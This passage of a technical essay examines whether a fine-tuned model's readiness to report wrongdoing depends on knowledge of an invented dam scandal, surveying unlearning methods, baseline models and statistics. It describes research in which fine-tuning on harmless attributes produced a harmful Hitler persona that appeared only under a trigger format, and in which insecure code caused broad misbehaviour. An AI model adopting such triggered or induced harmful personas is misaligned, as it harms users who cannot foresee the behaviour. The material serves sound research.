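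which never trained on the examples in S. Unlearning, which Triantafillou and colleagues define more narrowly than most researchers, aims at

A(D ∖ S_full)

where S_full contains every example in D of the concept or behaviour that S illustrates. If someone asks a company to remove their personal data, the company needs untraining. If it wants to remove dangerous knowledge and has only some sample texts, it needs unlearning.

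If the forget set is a single letter about the dam, untraining would change almost nothing, because the other accounts contain the same facts. Unlearning the event would mean removing what the model learned about it from all the accounts. The dam test needs removal that extends beyond the forget set, since no forget set can include every way of stating what Calder did.

But the deletion could also spread from the dam event to reporting wrongdoing in general, because "Calder sent the true readings to the regulator" is an example of both. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial set of examples does not uniquely specify the behaviour behind it. They also mention earlier work on a "ripple effect", in which a model that unlearns the steps for committing theft may also unlearn how to make a bomb. That is welcome if the aim is safety, but if the dam model unlearns reporting in general,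 the rate drops to 20% and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the behaviour needed the event knowledge.

Neither definition describes the model needed for the test. When the forget set contains all the accounts, both describe a model that never saw any of them, which would lack the disposition as well as the knowledge. Using a smaller part of the accounts as the forget set doesn't help, because the same sentences taught the model about both Calder and reporting.

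The experimenter can still make the deletion more likely to spread to other knowledge of the event than to the behaviour. The forget set can consist mostly of items about the dam's location, Calder's career, the inspection dates and the name of her firm, which have only the event in common, whereas items that all describe Calder's report would also share the behaviour. Short factual questions are also safer than whole stories in which someone decides to report, for much the same reason that Zhao and colleagues left out their programming problems. The retain set can include factual questions about other dams and real whistleblowers, to mark what the deletion should leave intact. To check that this material does not itself change the behaviour, the experimenter can train a copy of the dam model on the retain set alone and measure its reporting rate again.

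### Behaviour that rests on earlier knowledge

A forget set drawn from the accounts will miss any knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining, before fine-tuning. Betley, Cocola and colleagues show how much a small fine-tuning dataset can draw on such knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name that was used in the 19th century but is now obsolete. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were still the 19th century. It gave the number of American states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

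In another experiment, Betley and colleagues wrote questions and answers covering 90 attributes that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each was harmless and none identified him uniquely. The model fine-tuned on them nevertheless adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly harmful. When they gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with many more other harmless examples, the model behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used that format.

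Their tentative explanation treats fine-tuning as a rough form of Bayesian inference. Let D now be the bird answers and H a hypothesis about what sort of speaker gave them. Then

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

A modern assistant would be very unlikely to give only archaic names, so P(D | H) is tiny for that hypothesis. A 19th-century speaker and a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds explain the answers equally well, so the prior P(H) determines which is more probable. Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior comes from pretraining, where the data contained many 19th-century speakers and none who were old-fashioned only about birds. They present this as speculation, and it doesn't let them predict the effect of a new dataset.

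Separate evidence indicates that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the state of the model as well as the data. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning versions of a model saved at different points in its pretraining on the same insecure code, which earlier work had found can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways. This fine-tuning made some versions measurably worse and others slightly safer.

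A forget set based on the bird data would list the archaic names. Deleting them would not remove the model's knowledge of the telegraph or the 38 states. If the model still answered like a Victorian, the experimenter might conclude that the behaviour needed no stored knowledge, when it could depend entirely on the model's knowledge of the 19th century. Likewise, deleting the 90 attributes in the Hitler case would leave his biography in place. Betley and colleagues did not delete any knowledge, so we don't know whether either behaviour would persist.

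Ruth Calder is invented, but the accounts may have brought out a figure the model already knew. This could be a general type, the honest employee who speaks up. Reporting based on such a type is still a disposition, because the definition concerns how the model acts, not where it learned to act that way. The figure could also come from a particular case, such as the engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The model might then be replaying an event that appears nowhere in the fine-tuning data.

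An experimenter could look for such cases by comparing the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues did this for a model that gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions after they had fine-tuned it to name only Israeli dishes. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but those related to Israeli food had not. If the same comparison on the dam model showed that features related to Challenger had become more active, the experimenter should delete the model's knowledge of that event too. If the dam event were real, the forget set would also need to include facts about it that appear only in the pretraining data.

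### The list for the dam model

| Knowledge | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names, roles and dates: Ruth Calder, the Vellan dam, her firm | Delete | They identify the event and may act as cues for the rest. |
| The copied readings, Calder's report, her reasons, the regulator's order | Delete | This is the event itself. |
| Paraphrases, nicknames, and the same plot with other names | Delete | The model could recall the event in any of these forms. |
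| Details that together reveal what happened | Delete | The model could reconstruct the event from them. |
| How dams, reservoirs and pressure gauges work | Keep | The model knew this before fine-tuning. |
| What regulators do, what reporting wrongdoing means, why false records are harmful | Keep | Without this, the model could not report anything. |
| Stock phrases about duty that recur in the accounts | Doubtful | They state no facts about the event but could support surface mimicry. |
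| Principles that Calder expresses in interviews | Doubtful | They are facts about her and also general rules. |
| The belief that reporting turns out well | Doubtful | The model may have learned it only from this event. |
| Real cases of whistleblowing | Doubtful | Most are general knowledge, but the model may be replaying one of them. |

Details that reveal the event only in combination are the easiest to overlook. Suppose one account mentions that only Calder had access to the true readings, and another that the regulator received them from inside the firm. Neither states that Calder reported the firm, but together they imply it.

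Separating the event from the behaviour is partly a matter of choosing how abstract a description must be before it is kept. "Calder sent the Vellan readings to the regulator" should clearly be deleted. So should "an engineer found old pressure readings in a new dam report and told the regulator", because the plot is recognisable without names. "People should report wrongdoing" should clearly be kept. "An employee who finds a falsified record takes it to an outside authority" falls between these. It summarises the dam story, but it also describes what the model does at the clinic, so deleting it would mean deleting the behaviour itself. It should be kept, although the model may then retain a bare outline of the plot. Scenarios that do not fit this outline, such as the one about the bullied trainees, can be used to test whether the model relies on it.

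The experimenter can run two deletions on separate copies of the model, a narrow one that spares the doubtful items and a wide one that includes them. If the model reports in 78% of scenarios after the narrow deletion and 75% after the wide one, the doubtful items made little difference. If the rates are 78% and 35%, either some of those items were supporting the behaviour or the larger deletion did more damage to the model. A control deletion of the same size helps to distinguish between these explanations, and deleting one group of doubtful items at a time can show which group matters. The experimenter should write both deletion lists before seeing any results, because moving a few doubtful items afterwards could make the behaviour appear to disappear when it would otherwise have survived.

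## Comparison models that never learned the event

A model that had lost every fact about Ruth Calder would still guess some answers about her correctly, such as who received the true readings, so the experimenter can't require a score of zero after the deletion. The right standard is the score of a never-exposed model, which has not trained on the event but otherwise resembles the dam model as closely as possible. If the dam model answers the questions no better than the never-exposed model after the deletion, the knowledge is gone, as far as those questions can show.

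A model that never learned the material can still earn a high score by guessing. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. Two language models scored 0.36 and 0.44 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers before training on this material, and 0.98 and 0.87 after. Some of the early overlap probably comes from the author's name, which appears in the questions and in many answers. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) used a biology benchmark with four options per question. Random guessing gives 25%, but always picking the longest option gave 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues made a version that left out the questions three other models could guess from the options alone.

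A score below the never-exposed model's is a warning too. If never-exposed models name the regulator 60% of the time and the deleted model never does, the deletion has taught the model to avoid the answer. To do that, the model must still distinguish this question from others.

### Repeating the fine-tuning without the event

Because Calder is fictional, the model before fine-tuning is already a never-exposed model and requires no extra training. However, the dam model has also learned what accounts of inspection scandals usually contain, which could improve its guesses. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology documents, the models' scores on real biology questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them exploit clues in the questions.

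A closer comparison is a model fine-tuned on another invented event. The experimenter could write the same number of news reports, letters and interviews about Tomas Reyle, who discovers forged load tests at a bridge. This requires one more set of accounts and one more training run, which is practical for a small model, since Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards. But if Reyle also goes to the regulator, the comparison model will guess that Calder did, and its high score could hide residual recall in the deleted model. It is best to use both the original model, which gives a low estimate of what guessing achieves, and the bridge model, which gives a high one. A deleted model that clearly beats both has retained some knowledge of the event.

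Invented events are useful only if their details are hard to guess. In a first version of the TOFU data, GPT-4 gave most of the invented authors a birth year between 1970 and 1980, very often 1975, and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". Another language model might well guess the same details. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes in advance, and took title words from a list of real books. The developer of the dam accounts should likewise draw names and dates at random. Even then, a method that works on an invented event may not work on a real one, because facts learned in fine-tuning appear easier to delete than facts learned in pretraining.

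### Truth ratios and forget quality

TOFU also introduced a statistic for comparing a deleted model with a never-exposed one, and researchers still use it, for example in *TULIP* (2026). Maini and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 questions and answers. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which makes 40, 200 or 400 questions, and the retain set covers the rest. The reference model is another copy that they fine-tuned on the retain set alone. For each question q in the forget set, they calculated each model's truth ratio:

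R = [ average over false answers a of P(a | q)^(1/|a|) ] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

P is the probability the model gives an answer, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens. The exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. There are five false answers, and ã is a paraphrase of the correct one. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If the false answers average 0.2 and the paraphrase gets 0.8, R is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the correct answer. If a model has no knowledge of the fact, R should be nearer 1, though it will be lower when the correct answer is easy to guess.

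Each model now has one truth ratio per question. Let F_U(x) be the share of the deleted model's ratios that are at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the reference model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call it the forget quality and treat a high value as strong forgetting.

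Of four deletion methods tested on two models, none reached the usual threshold of 0.05 with the 40-question forget set. Some did with the larger sets, but the models that scored well had become unusable, and many produced gibberish.

### What a high p-value means

A high p-value means that the test did not find a clear difference. It is not evidence that the models are the same, although *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) treats it as a sign that the unlearning succeeded. The formula in TOFU shows how much the test can miss. With n questions for each model, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if

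D > 1.36 × √(2/n)

This threshold is about 0.30 for 40 questions, 0.14 for 200 and 0.10 for 400. Suppose that after the deletion the model still favours the true answer on 10 of 40 questions where the reference model doesn't, and their ratios otherwise match. D is then 0.25 and the p-value about 0.16, so the deletion passes the test even though a quarter of the material remains in the model.

In Maini and colleagues' checks, the result depended strongly on the number of questions. They compared the reference models with the original model, which had not trained on any of the authors. The p-values were 0.165 with 40 questions, 0.030 with 200 and 0.003 with 400. Under the formula, these p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.25, 0.15 and 0.13, so the p-value fell even as the gap shrank. The reference model and the authors differed between the three comparisons, but the p-value fell because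 the samples were larger.

Those checks also show that a low p-value is weak evidence of residual recall. Neither the original model nor the reference models had been trained on the invented authors in the forget set. Maini and colleagues describe the models as indistinguishable, yet two of the three p-values are below 0.05. The difference presumably comes from what the reference models learned about the other invented authors, which is a reason to include the bridge model among the comparisons for the dam.

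Damage to the model can also raise the p-value. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model outputting random words may give similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, and so match the reference model's ratios. They therefore report the model's general usefulness alongside forget quality. A match may also be temporary. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes runs in which forget quality peaked and then fell as the deletion went too far. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* evaluates the model after every pass through the data and reports the pass with the best forget quality. Choosing the highest of several p-values makes a match by chance more likely.

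To show that two models are practically the same, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, and the deleted dam model answers 14% of 400 questions correctly while the never-exposed model answers 12%. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 points. Because this extends past the limit, the experimenter can't claim that the two are equivalent. With 40 questions, the interval would be about three times as wide. It also helps to train several never-exposed models with different random seeds and measure how much they differ from one another.

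### Returning to the earlier state

Training a model on an event can displace things it already knew, which a model not trained on the event would still know. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning brings such knowledge back. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, and Llama 3 8B answered 65.8% of questions about them correctly. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Accuracy fell to 61.5% when the passages contained only false claims, and to 44.5% when each also included five true facts about other subjects.

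Rezaei and colleagues tried three methods of making the model unlearn the passages. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign the passages lower probability. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from the corrupted model's predictions. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the passages as answers to avoid, and pushes less hard as they become less probable. For one corrupted version, the table covers the questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model did not.

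| Method | Correct answer returned | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |
| KL | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |

Gradient ascent removed the wrong answer in nearly nine cases out of ten, so it would score well on a test that measured only forgetting. But it usually replaced that answer with another wrong one, and it also lost 32% of the facts that the corrupted model still had right. Across six versions of the corruption, NPO brought accuracy back to between 63% and 65%, while gradient ascent lowered it further every time.

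NPO did this without any text that contained the correct facts, so the corruption must have left them in the model. But the experiment may make NPO look more effective than it is, because Rezaei and colleagues confined both the corruption and the unlearning to the same small set of added parameters. NPO also failed after a broader corruption, in which they replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the methods raised it above 33%.

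The dam experimenter can use this method by recording the original model's answers before fine-tuning. After the deletion, the fine-tuned model's answers about real dams and pressure gauges should match that record. For questions about Calder, wrong answers matter as well as right ones. If the original model guesses that she sent the readings to the regulator, a newspaper or her manager, and the model names a football club after the deletion, the deletion has damaged it. The comparison should leave out the reporting rate, because a model restored in every respect would again report in only 20% of scenarios.

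### Filtering the pretraining data

If the event is real, the original model may have learned about it in pretraining. The experimenter would then have to pretrain a new model on data that doesn't mention the event. O'Brien and colleagues did this for a whole subject, biology knowledge that could be used for harm. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered versions. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

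The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, less than 1% of the computing used for training. Most of the computing goes into pretraining a model from scratch, which this method requires. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated benchmarks and no better than chance on one form of the biology test.

The filtered models also resisted learning the subject through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards applied after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations when they relate to the unwanted subject, but it quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models therefore provide a baseline for how slowly a model learns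 a subject it has not been trained on, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms.

The filtered models still did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defence withstood further training combined with such passages. The scenarios in the dam test therefore must not supply the deleted story. A prompt that describes an engineer comparing old and new pressure readings could give the model back what the deletion removed.

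Filtering also seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers' models, trained on data with toxic text removed, were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a propensity such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, a model could lose the facts about Calder and still be ready to report wrongdoing. But this is a hypothesis about pretraining, and nobody in these experiments deleted an event to see what behaviour remained.

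O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so other researchers can delete the subject from the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. This pair is less suitable for studying a single event. A filter for the Challenger disaster might also remove much of what the model would learn about spaceflight and engineering ethics, so the comparison model would lack far more than knowledge of the event.

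### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

A model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier can't have memorised the First World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of Polish from before 1918, lists several other families, including Ranke-4B, whose versions have training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

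Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on 1,744 historical events. Each model read a description of an event and had to explain it and give the year. The table shows how often each model gave correct information beyond the description, whether or not it got the year right. The results for TypewriterLM, talkie and GPT-1900 are from versions tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Training text ends | Events before that date | Events after it |
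|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero is almost no evidence of a clean cutoff, because the model recalls hardly anything from before 1875 either. The dam model's failure to answer questions about Calder after deletion also means little unless the model can still answer comparable questions about something it should know.

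The cutoffs are imperfect. TypewriterLM had some knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to volumes of long-running series that a library had catalogued under the year the series began. They also report that talkie correctly identified who was American president in 1936, which they count as leakage. But Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so the answer could have been a lucky guess.

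Researchers also look for leakage by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from each year. In the historical models that Luo and colleagues tested, this probability began to fall for events shortly before the cutoff, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese trained on text up to 1840, cautions that such a fall does not by itself identify the cutoff. Other models of older text showed the same pattern, including one whose training data contained the work used for the test.

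For a known historical event, these models can show what someone could have guessed beforehand. They could also improve the simulations in which Hua and colleagues hid the names of the powers of 1914. TypewriterLM could play those governments under their real names. If a world war still broke out, the model's memory of the outcome would be unlikely to explain it. Researchers could also fine-tune a fixed-date model on accounts of a real later event. Apart from any leakage, its knowledge of the event would come only from those accounts, as with the invented dam.

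These comparison models have practical limits. TypewriterLM answered 43% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters, so its diplomacy might make little sense. Style also affects the comparison. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in 19th-century prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% and the modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. A model whose training text ends in 1930 has never read about a space shuttle, so its ignorance of Challenger is too broad to be a useful baseline. Model families with yearly versions allow a closer match, but two versions a year apart still differ in everything else people wrote about that year.

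### When only a released model is available

Most experimenters have to start from a model someone else trained. If the event is invented, or happened after the model's training data ended, the original model can serve as the never-exposed comparison, as Llama 3 8B did for the false facts in RESTOR. The experimenter should still ask it about the event first, because a model's stated cutoff date can differ from its effective one.

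If the released model has already read about the event, no exact comparison exists, but some substitutes are available:

- **An older released model.** One whose training ended before the event can show what guessing achieves. It may also be less capable, so the experimenter should compare the two models on events that both have met and allow for the difference.
- **Invented counterparts.** The experimenter can ask the released model the same kinds of question about several fictional events. Its accuracy there estimates how well this particular model guesses, although real events may be more or less predictable than invented ones.
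- **Questions that are hard to guess.** No general knowledge reveals the reference number of a memo or the day of a meeting, so a correct answer is good evidence of recall. The weakness is that a model can forget a memo's number and still remember what the engineer did.
- **An instruction to forget.** *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model its memory ends on a given date. This costs almost nothing, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues' objection applies, because the model still contains the knowledge.

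The first three have different weaknesses, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one result. If the older model scores 15% on the questions, the released model scores 12% on questions about invented counterparts, and the deleted model scores 40%, some knowledge of the event has almost certainly survived the deletion. If the deleted model scores 14%, it is close to the estimated guessing rate, but this doesn't show that it behaves as though it had never learned the event.

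## Deleting the event knowledge

Most deletion methods are a further round of training with two aims: the model should lose the forget set and keep the retain set. The training therefore minimises a combined loss:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sorted twelve methods into three families according to what L_forget rewards. Five methods drive the model's answers away from the ones it gave before, four disrupt its internal activations on the forget set, and three train it to refuse.

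Fan and colleagues measured forgetting, general usefulness and resistance to attack, but did not test whether a disposition learned in fine-tuning survives the deletion. For the dam model, we have to infer this from how each method works and from the damage it does elsewhere.

### Making the old answers less likely

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. Gradient difference lowers it on the retain set but raises it on the forget set:

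L(θ) = −CE_forget(θ) + CE_retain(θ)

The cross-entropy has no upper limit. A token contributes 0.1 if its probability is 0.9, 4.6 if it is 0.01, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. Training can therefore keep improving its objective by making improbable text even less probable, which can ruin the model. The retain term limits the damage, most reliably on text that resembles the retain set.

Gradient difference acts on words, whatever they are about. If the forget set includes a question about who received the true readings, the method makes "the regulator" a less likely answer. The model has to use the same words to report the clinic, so a fall in the reporting rate may only mean that the model has become less likely to write "regulator". The retain set should therefore include factual questions to which "the regulator" is the correct answer.

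Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Rezaei and colleagues found much better than gradient ascent at restoring displaced facts, limits how far the training goes. Let r be the current probability of the old answer divided by its probability before the deletion. Then

L_forget(θ) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the experimenter chooses. At the start, r is 1 and NPO pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β = 1, the push is only about 2% as strong once r has fallen to 0.01.

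NPO can still badly damage a model's other abilities. Fan and colleagues used it to delete hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. On multiple-choice tests of general ability, the model scored about as well as one treated with a method from the activation family. It did much worse on tasks that required written answers, such as following detailed instructions or solving mathematical word problems. The dam scenarios also require a written answer, so a good multiple-choice score would not show that the model can still handle them. The control deletion should include written tasks of similar length.

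### Disrupting the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations at a chosen layer instead of the output. Its forget loss is

L_forget(θ) = average of ‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖²

M_θ(x) is the model's activation at that layer for a text x from the forget set, u is a fixed random vector, and c is a scaling factor. Training replaces whatever the layer represented for each of these texts with the same meaningless vector. The retain loss keeps the activations for other texts close to their original values.

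Fan and colleagues judged RMU the best method in the family that best combines forgetting with usefulness. But the model can learn to produce the random vector in response to a superficial cue, such as a name. It would then fail on any question that mentions Ruth Calder, even though it could still use its knowledge of her when her name was absent. The cue could also be too broad. If it is a set of words such as "inspection", "records" and "regulator", the clinic scenario will trigger it too, and the model will fail to report because it can't process the text.

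### Training the model to refuse

The simplest method in the third family uses a cross-entropy loss to train the model to answer every question in the forget set with some version of "I don't know". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, can also teach this refusal by treating it as the better answer and the original answer as the worse. Fan and colleagues found that DPO kept the model's performance on written tasks close to the original. A related method that enforces the refusal more strictly was much more damaging.

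Refusal suits a company that must stop its model from discussing someone's private life, but it has two drawbacks for the dam test. First, a model that always refuses can't make even the guesses that a never-exposed model would make. Second, the refusals may spread to the false bills. If the model responds to them by saying that it cannot verify the information, the experimenter will count a failure to report that is unrelated to whether the behaviour needed the event knowledge.

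### Deleting the Challenger disaster

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, deleted knowledge of real events that three models had acquired in pretraining. The topics were the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, they listed 25 facts and wrote three types of question about them, which form part of a dataset called SUITE:

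- **Direct questions** name the event and ask for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- **Reverse questions** give the fact and ask for the event, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- **Indirect questions** leave out the name, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

Every question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of them. The deletion training uses only direct and reverse questions, so the indirect questions test whether the forgetting extends to a type of question that wasn't used in training.

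SUITE's other questions test knowledge that the model should keep. They are arranged in sixteen tiers of increasing distance from the event, starting with other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year it first flew, and continuing to other shuttles, accidents and space missions. Some questions have the same form as a forget question but are about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others share only a word, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the Mariana Trench.

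Peleg and colleagues also developed a deletion method, JensUn++, that trains the model to refuse. They first asked each model about things it couldn't know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day, and based the refusal on its reply. For Llama, the refusal was "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Training then compares probability distributions over the next token, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

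JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, JS can't exceed a fixed limit (log 2), so the forget loss can't grow indefinitely. The two losses are averages over the examples of

L_retain: Σₜ wₜ × JS(current model, original model)

L_forget: Σₜ wₜ × JS(current model, refusal)

where t runs over the tokens of the answer. The retain loss therefore keeps the whole distribution where it was, including the model's uncertainty and its mistakes. The first token gets half of the total weight wₜ, because an answer that starts wrongly seldom recovers.

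Three additions make the method more reliable. In half the cases, the training text starts with the refusal. In the rest, it starts with part of the true answer and then switches to the refusal, so the model learns to refuse even if a prompt supplies the first few words of the answer. The method also rescales the forget loss at each training step so that neither loss dominates. Finally, it pairs each forget question with a retain question of the same form, because otherwise a model might learn to refuse every fill-in-the-blank question.

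The table shows the results for the Challenger disaster on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. JensUn is the earlier version of the method.

| Method | Facts known: direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Retain questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 4% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 45.2% |
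| NPO | 8% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 8% | 68% | 96% | 100% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.5% |

RMU does as well as NPO on direct questions, but adding the reverse and indirect questions recovered all 25 facts. In a related run, Peleg and colleagues found that RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", even in unrelated questions, and ignored "challenger" in lower case. This is the worst kind of failure for the dam test because the model would appear to know nothing about Calder when asked about her by name, but could use all of its knowledge at the clinic, where nobody mentions her. The experimenter would then mistake recall for a disposition.

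The training questions mattered about as much as the method. Peleg and colleagues repeated the deletions with a simpler set, which had only direct questions to forget and only questions on neighbouring topics to retain. With this set, NPO left 96% of the facts recoverable instead of 12%. JensUn++ left only 4%, but it also removed related knowledge, and accuracy on questions about the shuttle's other history fell from 44% in the original model to zero.

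With the full training set, the loss was much smaller. Peleg and colleagues deleted the four topics one after another with JensUn++, then tested the closest tier for the three topics that have one. Llama's score fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, and the score of Ministral, another 3-billion-parameter model, fell from 38.7% to 29.3%. There seem to have been 75 questions in all, so the drops are about four and seven questions. On the most distant tiers, Llama's score fell from 57.2% to 54.6%. The readiness to report is presumably more closely related to what Calder did than a shuttle's first flight is to its last, so the closest tier is a better guide to the risk than the overall average.

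The zeros in the table probably overstate how well deletion works, because Peleg and colleagues chose each method's settings using this model and this event. The other topics are a fairer test. After all four deletions, Llama produced no facts about the first three topics but still produced 12% of those about Britney Spears. Attempts to trick it, such as asking in French or assigning it a role, recovered no more facts.

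JensUn++ also removes lucky guesses, which should be fairly common here because only five shuttles went into space. After the four deletions, none of Llama's answers to the forget questions were gibberish with JensUn++, compared with 84% with gradient difference and 77% with JensUn.

An experimenter could use most of this design for the dam, but train the model to match the original model's distribution of answers to each question about Calder, instead of training it to refuse. The original model here is the one before fine-tuning, so the trained model's guesses would be no better than those of a model never exposed to the event. This training must exclude the scenarios, because the original model reports only 20% of the time in them.

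The experimenter should also choose the strength of the deletion using only the knowledge questions and the retain set, before running the scenarios. When Peleg and colleagues doubled JensUn++'s learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the share of Challenger facts still known fell from 96% to 4%, while the retain score fell only from 51.1% to 49.5%. With such an abrupt change, an experimenter could easily try several strengths and keep the one that gave the reporting rate they wanted.

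### Copying the model into another network

All these methods adjust the network that originally learned the event, and knowledge of the event can remain in that network without showing in its outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model that had never seen the deleted material, but it still relearned that material much faster than the other model did. Their remedy is to train a different network to reproduce what the model still does after the deletion.

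Lee and colleagues first apply one of three ordinary deletion methods, gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability on the forget set. The model that results from any of these methods becomes the teacher. They then distil it into a student, a network of the same design that starts with random parameters, by training the student on unlabelled text to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student has no obvious way to learn knowledge that the teacher no longer expresses.

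The experiments used models with 100 million parameters. One model had learned English and Korean and was supposed to lose Korean. Another had learned arithmetic and was supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The students were much slower to relearn the deleted skill than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slow as a model that had never learned it. The arithmetic teacher got 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right after RMU, compared with 80% after MaxEnt, and the RMU teacher's student relearned the deleted skills faster than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

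Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher and repairing it. They call this method UNDO. The damaged network's parameters are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_teacher + α × β × N

where N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the network is entirely new. Distillation then repairs the copy. More damage gave more resistance and cost more computing. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing. On Gemma 2 2B, a model pretrained by Google, a lighter version lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that too little repair was responsible, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

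In the dam test, distillation can give the student a disposition that the original model lacked. Suppose the first deletion only suppresses the original model's knowledge of Calder, and this hidden knowledge still makes it report wrongdoing. If the distillation text includes stories of fraud, the student learns to give reporting a high probability in such stories without learning about Calder. The experimenter then sees the student report 80% of the time and wrongly concludes that the original model had a disposition.

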